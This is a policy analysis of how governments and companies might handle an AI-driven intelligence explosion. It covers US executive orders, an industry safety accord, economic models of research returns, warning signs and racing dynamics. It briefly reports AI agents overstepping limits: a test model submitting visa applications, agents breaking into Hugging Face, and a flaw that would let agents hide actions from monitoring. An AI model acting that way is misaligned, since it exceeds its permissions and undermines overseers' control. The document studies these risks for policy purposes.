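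The risk of falling behind China also varies greatly between policies. A two-year ban would last three times as long as an eight-month lead. An audit that delayed each developer by two weeks in total would use up about 6% of that lead. A requirement to guard models against theft might even extend it, since a Chinese company that stole an American model would catch up immediately. Fear of losing the lead to China is therefore a serious objection to a long American halt but a poor one to reporting or security rules.

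In *Accelerating AI* (2010), John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposed some technologists' proposal that humanity give up dangerous lines of research altogether. He argued that no government could verify that others had given up AI. States already struggle to verify agreements on nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large facilities. AI would be harder to monitor because a small team could write the software on ordinary computers. Governments would also have strong reasons to cheat, since AI would be valuable in war. A ban would therefore leave AI development to the countries that disobeyed it.

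McGinnis did want governments to fund research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that would not endanger people, through grants awarded by panels of scientists. This would give safer designs a head start without requiring officials to decide which research to forbid. He also expected AI to help society foresee and manage the dangers of other fast-moving technologies, and he counted this as a reason to speed up AI development.

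His argument about verification is now weaker for the most capable models, which need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that are much easier to find than a few programmers. But better algorithms still leave little physical trace, so he may still be right about the software research that matters most in an intelligence explosion. His proposal to fund safety research holds up better. Grants do not depend on what China does, and someone who rejects every restriction proposed earlier in this debate could still support them.

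### What the administration has asked of companies

Trump set out his approach to AI in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to strengthen their computer defences and design a voluntary framework for advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or clearance for new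 models.

The framework would miss much of an intelligence explosion even if every company took part. It selects models by their skill at hacking, and a model could be excellent at AI research without standing out in hacking tests. The 30-day period also runs up to a model's release, so it would never start for a model that a company kept for its own researchers.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. In official documents the phrase can therefore mean ordinary AI rather than the superhuman systems that Sanders and Casar want to ban. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

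The same day, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four things:

- It will monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
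- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

These promises apply during training, so they cover models the public never sees, which is an improvement on the June framework. But none of them requires a company to measure how much of its research is done by AI systems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common test method and has no government-appointed auditor. The signatories will meet to develop standards themselves.

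No law enforces the Accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding". A moral promise depends heavily on the people who made it, and one of them, Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, has since resigned, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that publicly broke its promise, as it has against companies that broke their privacy promises, but it would have to show that the company had misled consumers. The Accord's text says it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

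The companies have at least accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but none of the reported milestones requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

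Trump announced Clayton's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The charter they adopted at their first formal meeting, on 15 October, gave them 120 days, until about 12 February, to recommend how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that they commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The advisers could interpret the last of these to include automated research.

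An early case for the task force was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification of such incidents. Michael is to build a system for receiving these notifications. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to report breaches, so the administration has not ruled out such a requirement. Representative Lori Trahan objects that the task force has no lasting strategy with authority from Congress. This president or a later one could dissolve it.

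In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to work with Clayton's. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the new task force will coordinate prosecutions and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states, criminals and companies. This fits the view that existing law is enough, but an intelligence explosion could start with a company doing lawful research on its own computers, which would give prosecutors no crime to charge.

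### Which harms the companies would bear

Leaving safety to companies works best when they suffer from their own mistakes, which is true of only some dangers of automated research.

| Harm | Who would bear most of it | The company's own reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival steals a model | The company | Strong |
| An AI system sabotages the company's research | The company, at first | Strong, if it can detect the sabotage |
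| AI agents break into another firm | The other firm | Moderate, through lawsuits and lost customers |
| Someone uses a model to cause an epidemic | The public | Weak compared with the damage |
| One company gains overwhelming power | Everyone else | Possibly none, because the company benefits |
| People lose control of AI altogether | Everyone, including the company's staff | Strong, unless its leaders think a rival would build the system anyway |

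A company's interest can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 billion in delays and removes a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $20 billion and other people $500 billion. The developer has no financial reason to take the precaution, because it expects to save only $200 million by doing so, even though society as a whole expects to save $5.2 billion.

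Product-liability law is supposed to close this gap by making the developer pay for everyone's losses. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If this company were worth $100 billion, it could lose at most that much in the accident, even under perfect liability. The precaution would then save it an expected $1 billion, still half of what the precaution costs. Insurance of the kind Ball suggests would help only up to the amount the insurer could pay. In practice, victims would also have to prove which model caused the harm.

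Executives care about more than money, as Anthropic's decision to delay its next model suggests. Safety also attracts customers and staff. But a company that slows down has more reason to resume as its rivals gain. The incentive to be cautious is weakest where an explosion would be most dangerous, because the reward for finishing first would be larger and a company would lose more with each week of caution.

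### Whether regulation would protect the largest firms

Many opponents of regulation fear that the leading companies would use it against their competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains influence over its regulator and turns the rules to its own advantage. Large AI companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models, so officials would have to rely on them for advice. Large companies can also afford compliance more easily. A $5 million audit would take 10% of a year's revenue for a company that brings in $50 million, but only 0.1% for one that brings in $5 billion.

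Clayton says his task force will promote AI and safety together, as the government once did with aviation. American aviation shows both the benefits and the danger of regulation. Since 1926 the federal government has protected passengers by requiring licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, and flying has become extremely safe. But a separate agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly between states. The board mostly protected established airlines from competition, and from 1938 until deregulation in 1978 it let no new airline join the major carriers.

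Lawmakers can reduce the danger by limiting the duties to the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act would reserve its heaviest duties for developers with the largest revenues and AI budgets, so a start-up would not face them until it grew that large. This gives small firms a slight advantage over large ones. But a software-driven intelligence explosion could let a much smaller company build something dangerous, and a threshold based on money would not cover that company.

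A threshold also does not stop the largest companies from weakening the rules that apply to them. Ball worries that his private verifiers could become too lenient, or could join the industry in lobbying for rules that keep out new competitors. He wants any law that creates the verifiers to address both risks directly.

The same worry applies to leaving the companies alone. Six of them will write the Accord's safety standards together, and Huang was advising the president on AI policy while Nvidia was selling the chips. When a federal agency writes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, consider public objections and defend the rule in court if someone sues. A start-up that thinks the Accord's standards favour its larger rivals has no such right to object.

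## How likely an explosion is, and whether it would be noticed in time

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, as opponents of regulation point out, but economists and AI researchers have tried to work out what one would require. Most of them use a simple model from the economics of innovation. The evidence on whether AI research meets the model's requirement is thin and partly contradictory.

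### The model behind r

Chan and colleagues give the model in the supplement to their paper. It describes AI research after full automation, when AI systems do all of the work on a fixed stock of chips, and it ignores shortages of compute and data:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

- *A* is the quality of the AI software, and *dA/dt* is how fast it improves.
- *E* is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for their ability.
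- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste.
- β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers improve the software at half the percentage rate once it is twice as good.

Under full automation, more efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power λ, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2 to the power β, because the problems get harder. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β.

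The link between *E* and *A* is less obvious when better software makes AI researchers smarter rather than cheaper. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion, but admit this is questionable.

The table compares two cases. The first uses averages of published estimates, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The second uses invented values, with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, so r is 0.7. In both cases, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the present pace.

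| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 24 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 107 months |
| Pace of progress afterwards | About 11 times today's | Less than a sixth of today's |

The left-hand column is the source of Chan and colleagues' projection that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. In the right-hand column, the software still becomes 512 times better, but it takes nine years, and each step takes longer than the last.

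The projection could be too slow because it starts from today's pace. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) predicts that the number of automated researchers will speed up research before the feedback loop has any effect.

The model also cannot hold for long, because if the doubling times in the left-hand column kept shrinking at the same rate, the software would become infinitely good in the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues accept that the model stops applying before that month, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Eventually r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

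### How well anyone knows r

The estimates in the left-hand column come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). They used historical data on progress in three subfields of AI, and measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% ranges in a note as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two ranges include values at which progress would fade.

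Even these ranges understate the uncertainty. AI companies were rapidly adding chips throughout the period, so progress that seems to come from better software may have depended on more hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a developer trains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones otherwise. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than in estimates from historical data.

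The value of r could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after the initial training, which have been substantial. Counting authors could bias the estimate either way, depending on whether the neighbouring fields left out of the count grew faster or slower than those included.

The value of 1.40 for λ is odd. Economists usually assume that λ is no higher than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers increases the speed of progress by a factor of more than two and a half. The estimate may be this high because it has picked up the effect of the extra chips. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, so the odd value affects how much to trust the estimate of r more than it affects the timing.

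These figures are better evidence that an explosion is possible than that it is likely. They also describe what would happen after full automation, which may be years away or never come. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI systems can complete research projects that take several months. But those extrapolations extend a trend measured on test tasks, and GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

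### Shortages of chips, people and time

The basic model assumes that automated researchers never have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu examined that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Whitfill is the economist who estimated r with Ho, so the two studies do not come from opposing sides.

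The question is whether researchers can replace computing power, for instance by designing smaller and better-chosen experiments.

Whitfill and Wu used companies' purchases to study how easily computing power can replace researchers. Over the period they studied, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily make that substitution should have responded by buying far more computing power per researcher. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a software-driven explosion is possible. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, so that even a fixed number of human researchers could set one off. They consider that fairly implausible.

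Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can readily replace computing power. They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Such experiments became more expensive even as chips became cheaper, because the models grew quickly. The second estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

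So the same data support either conclusion, depending on whether research on larger models needs proportionally larger experiments. The data are also poor. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, from one news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but if the ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

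In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company gets only a one-off gain from using small experiments to predict large results, an approach often cited by people who expect an explosion. If experiments a thousandth of full size are good enough, the company can run a thousand times as many. To escape the bottleneck, though, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

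A shortage of people could have a similar effect while some tasks still need them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity that holds even if computing power is unlimited:

$$\overline{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here *L* is the amount of human labour, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how far progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If σ is 0, every task is indispensable, and capacity cannot exceed ten times what the people could achieve alone. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundred times. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do 99% of the tasks, the ceiling is ten thousand times. A few tasks that AI cannot do would therefore limit an explosion, but the limit could be far above anything society is ready for.

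In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord points out that models like Chan and colleagues' treat improvement as continuous, whereas AI systems improve in steps. He calls the time needed for one round of the feedback loop the generation time. Capabilities can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and he thinks it will almost certainly reach a minimum above zero. Progress could still speed up for a while as machines replace people and each round gets shorter. It would then settle into a fast but steady rate of growth and eventually level off.

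This rules out the most extreme scenarios, but not an explosion that compresses years of progress into months. Large training runs now take about three months. If improved systems could join the workforce only that often, then by a rough estimate the tenfold speed-up in the case where r is 1.4 would arrive after about 27 months instead of 17. Governments would gain ten useful months but would then face much the same problem.

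### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself today

Most of these arguments concern a future in which AI systems do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to speed itself up, without more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- the return to research, which is the same ratio as r, although they count computing power as well as labour among the research inputs;
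- the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI;
- the increase in capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they set the return to research at 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports on the usefulness of coding agents that the actual gain has been around 9% per point. At that rate, seven points do not quite double research productivity.

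By this estimate, AI research is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' projection, which starts only when automation is complete.

The margin is also much less certain than the two percentages make it look. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about 2.5 times a year for the initial training of the largest models to ten times a year for the whole process. The threshold rises from 15% to about 18% if the lower figure is right, but falls to about 7% if the higher one is, in which case the loop would already be strong enough. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that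 the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but no outsider knows how large that share has become.

An acceleration might also be brief. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as making a model run faster. Suppose a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. AI researchers might quickly raise that to nearly 100%, but they can only double its speed this way once. Progress would surge and then slow as the parts that AI could not improve began to limit the overall pace.

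### What the companies' own figures show

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI systems completed on their own with only high-level human supervision, and report that the share was 1% in March. Anthropic acknowledged when it published the ratings in September that its own models had made them. A rater that is always too generous would still show the trend correctly, but if a newer model did the rating in later months, part of the increase could come from the change of rater.

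Even if accurate, the 26% figure would be a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. By Amdahl's law, research would go only about 35% faster if AI systems did that share of the work instantly. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. It could be smaller if Claude leads many minor projects that nobody would otherwise have done, since these would raise its share of the work without bringing the next model closer.

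Measures of code output have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, and that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That eightfold increase is larger than any plausible speedup in AI progress over the period, because code is only one input to research and its usefulness does not rise in proportion to the number of lines.

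In a METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. People can misjudge how much AI helps them, and Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the reported gains hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear.

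METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were growing about twice as fast as before is closer to what governments need to know. But it does not show that AI systems caused the speedup. Leading companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and the supply of AI chips has grown at least as quickly. Separating the causes would require the breakdown of research spending that companies keep private.

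### What researchers expect

Because there is so little data, the judgement of AI researchers carries some weight. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

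Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought that producing ideas would be easy and that the obstacle would be recognising the good ones.

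Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. Each group had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched confident predictions of a plateau fail year after year. Academics worked in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that a colleague who raised the subject risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics replied that the companies attract believers and depend on investors who like to hear about rapid progress. Access to unreleased models does help company researchers judge what AI can do next month, but it helps them less in judging whether progress will stall at an obstacle nobody has reached yet.

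Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer about secrecy, half expected companies to keep their best research models for themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for secrecy were that a release would help competitors and that the company would want its chips for its own research. Those who expected a release pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy investors.

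The researchers were split over red lines, meaning fixed limits on AI capabilities that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if crossed. One called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both supporters and opponents saw that a limit precise enough to enforce might not match the actual danger, and worried that it might come too early and block harmless work, or too late to be useful. According to the paper's abstract, almost all of them favoured measures based on transparency, though the interviews contain only five clear statements of preference for transparency over fixed limits. The most common ideas were mandatory reports on automation, more information about internal use, and meaningful human oversight.

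The study is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal contacts and recommendations. Those who found the subject important were probably more willing to talk. The interviews also took place before most of the increase in automation that Anthropic reports. Participants most often named coding ability as the milestone that would change their minds, and AI systems now write most of the code at leading companies. That should have persuaded some of the sceptics, although it is little evidence of whether AI can choose good research ideas.

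### Why new data may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance because people at their workshop in July 2025 had different pictures of how automation works, and those pictures predict much the same observations at first. They describe four:

- AI systems do more and more of the research, each gain speeds up the next, and progress explodes.
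- AI systems do more and more of the research, but each round of work yields less than the last, and progress fizzles out.
- AI systems do some kinds of work very well, but the remaining kinds hold back the whole.
- People keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so progress may be very fast but still depends on them.

In all four cases, AI takes over coding and routine experiments early, and companies report large increases in the share of work it does. Anthropic's rise from 1% to 26% therefore fits all of them. The cases diverge only when AI has finished the easier tasks, and by then an explosion might already have started.

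Each side can also explain evidence that seems to count against it. In 2025, leading models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools and predicted that the problem would soon disappear. When AI masters a new task, the sceptics can answer that the task was unusually easy to describe and check. These replies are reasonable, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve. Even if nobody has hit a bottleneck so far, there may still be one ahead.

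Tests of AI systems are least informative about the most important abilities. Toner and colleagues divide research work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a whole research programme. At the beginning of 2026, they knew of several tests for the lowest level, a few for the second and none for the top two. Full automation requires all four. Data about the highest levels may appear only shortly before AI reaches them, so Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly it advances through the lower ones.

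Ord points out that, mathematically, a process can speed up for any finite period and then level off, so no run of past results can prove that it will explode. Whether progress is speeding up can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, but the same improvement is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A government that wants to treat acceleration as a warning sign has to choose the scale beforehand, or people will argue about the scale when the warning comes.

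### How much warning there would be

Some observations would still be worth more than others, and they would arrive at very different times.

| Observation | What it would favour | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with extra AI researchers make much faster progress without extra chips | An explosion | Possibly well before full automation, if companies run the experiment |
| Teams with extra AI researchers wait for chips and gain little | Slower progress | Equally early |
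| AI climbs from engineering to experiments to research ideas at shrinking intervals | An explosion | Early for the lower rungs, very late for the top |
| Each gain in capability raises research productivity by more than the last | An explosion | Before the loop can sustain itself, if the trend is gradual |
| Each new generation of AI takes less time to build | An explosion | Once acceleration has begun |
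| Companies cut their research staff because AI has replaced them | An explosion | Late, perhaps after full automation |
| People keep finding important research tasks that AI cannot do | Slower progress | Continuously, but the next model could change it |
| Progress surges in work that is easy to check and then stalls | Slower progress | Only after the surge |

The experiments in the first two rows would give the most warning because they test the main obstacle directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much research labour and computing power each team gets and compare the results, using AI systems instead of human researchers to save money. Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be even cheaper. The managers would be guessing, but they make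 decisions about these resources every week.

Training compute would be a poor warning sign, for the same reason that compute thresholds become less useful over time. Forethought's report concludes that someone would have to follow the research inside each company and test its best internal systems. Ord proposes that companies report their generation times, which would show whether the loop was getting faster but not how much each round achieved.

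The case in which r is 1.4 roughly shows how little time an alarm based on the speed of progress would leave. The pace of progress doubles about nine and a half months after full automation and reaches ten times today's pace after 17 months. A government that waited for the pace to double would have less than eight months before the tenfold mark. If it then spent six months confirming that the change was real, it would have less than two months left.

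A shortage of chips or a long generation time would lengthen these intervals, and a sudden initial increase in the workforce would shorten them. An earlier alarm would be wrong more often, because a temporary surge in easy-to-check work looks like the start of an explosion. In this example, a government that wanted a year to respond would have to act when AI progress was only about a third faster than today, a difference that one unusually good model might produce.

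## Whether competing companies can be monitored

An alarm based on the speed of AI progress works only if someone outside the companies can see the underlying figures, and competition gives each company reasons to keep them secret. A rival that learned how fast a company was progressing would know how hard to compete, and could copy the company's methods if it learned those too.

### Why the research is easy to hide

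Apart from its chips, a frontier developer's most valuable asset is its knowledge of what works, and much of that knowledge can be stated briefly. A method that makes training a fifth cheaper may consist of a few lines of code, or of the fact that an approach everyone had abandoned works at large scale. Such a method would save $200 million on a $1 billion training run, and one researcher could explain it to another in a short conversation.

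Companies usually protect such ideas as trade secrets, since a patent would require them to publish. American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shares too much with outsiders can lose that protection. California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company there has to assume that some of its researchers will soon work for a rival, so it may limit what each of them knows. An inspector who asks how the company does its research may therefore be asking for information that it hides from some of its own staff.

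The products on sale may reveal less and less about this research. Many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems for themselves. One thought that $100,000 of computing might produce as much research as $1 million in researchers' salaries, in which case renting the chips to customers would be a waste. Another expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models that had learned from it. Anyone testing the public product would then be testing a weaker model than the one the company uses for research. The interviewees also pointed out that insiders leak and that AI companies like to boast. This might reveal that a company had passed some milestone, but it is poor evidence of whether people still supervise the work.

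Developers choose which figures to publish, so nobody can compare Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads with OpenAI's report on how fast its use of coding agents grew. Chan and colleagues call the voluntary figures "incomplete and uneven". Outside researchers can fill a few of the gaps, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that they use public sources to estimate developers' headcount and uses of compute. These estimates might reveal a surge in hardware or hiring, but they could miss a better algorithm, which requires neither.

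An auditor sees more than the public does, but only as much as the company allows. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported that their pilot review at OpenAI had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Reviewers would have to check the systems again to do so, and without a legal right of access they need the company's permission.

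### A model of the race

The fear that competition makes developers careless has a mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ (mu).
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
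- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

The letter *e* stands for enmity, which is 0 if a team does not care who wins and 1 if it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, so when µ is large, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

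Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. If none of the *n* teams knows any capability, even its own, they all choose

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses

$$s = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on Δ (delta), its lead over the second:

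$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety.

When µ is 2 and *e* is 1, two companies, A and B, each care only about winning without a disaster. If neither knows anything about capabilities, the first formula gives a safety level of 1. A company that dropped to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%, but its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%, so neither company has a reason to lower its safety level.

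Now suppose A privately learns that its capability is 1.5, and B privately learns that its own is 1.2. Under the second formula, each chooses a safety level of half its capability, so A picks 0.75 and B picks 0.6. A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

Then somebody publishes both capabilities. B can see that it is close behind A and would score 1.2 if it took no precautions. To stay ahead, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises the chance of disaster to 70%.

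Publication would have had the opposite effect if A's capability had been 1.8 and B's 0.4. A would have known that it could take every precaution and still win, whereas without publication it would have chosen a safety level of 0.9 in case B was strong.

| Chance of disaster | Neither knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
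| Capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

On average, the companies in this example are more dangerous when they know more about each other. Adding competitors also raises the risk. With five companies and the same values of µ and *e*, the average chance of disaster is 60% when no company has any information and about 67% in the other two cases.

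### Which assumptions matter

The ranking in the table is not very robust. If µ falls to 1 and enmity to 0.5, the average risk is 56% when each company knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's, so publication reduces the risk in that case. Armstrong and colleagues point out this exception. They also want to reduce enmity directly, by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams.

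Complete ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but nobody could choose it today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this condition because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now test their models constantly, and it would be reckless to stop. The practical comparison is therefore between companies that know only their own position and companies that also know everyone else's.

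The assumption that does the most work is that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace it with a contest in which luck plays a part. Their players are two states, but the mathematics would be the same for two companies. If *k* is capability minus safety, the chance that player 1 wins is

$$P_1 = \frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

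The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.1, a player wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50.

Luck changes the result because a close rival gains little by cutting safety slightly when chance may decide the race anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In the case they plot, the safer option switches when *m* is about 6.

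They also consider the case where the loser can cause a disaster as well as the winner. Both players then choose less safety, because each player alone is slowed by its caution, while its rival shares the benefit. This version fits AI companies better than the original, because a company can cause harm before anyone has won the race. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

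Today's competition between AI companies does not look very decisive. The leading American developers are usually a few months apart, they copy one another quickly, and customers can switch. On this model, that is a reason to expect openness about capabilities to do more good than harm at present. An intelligence explosion could make the competition more decisive, because a lead of a few weeks might become permanent. A disclosure that would otherwise be harmless could then push the company in second place to abandon its precautions.

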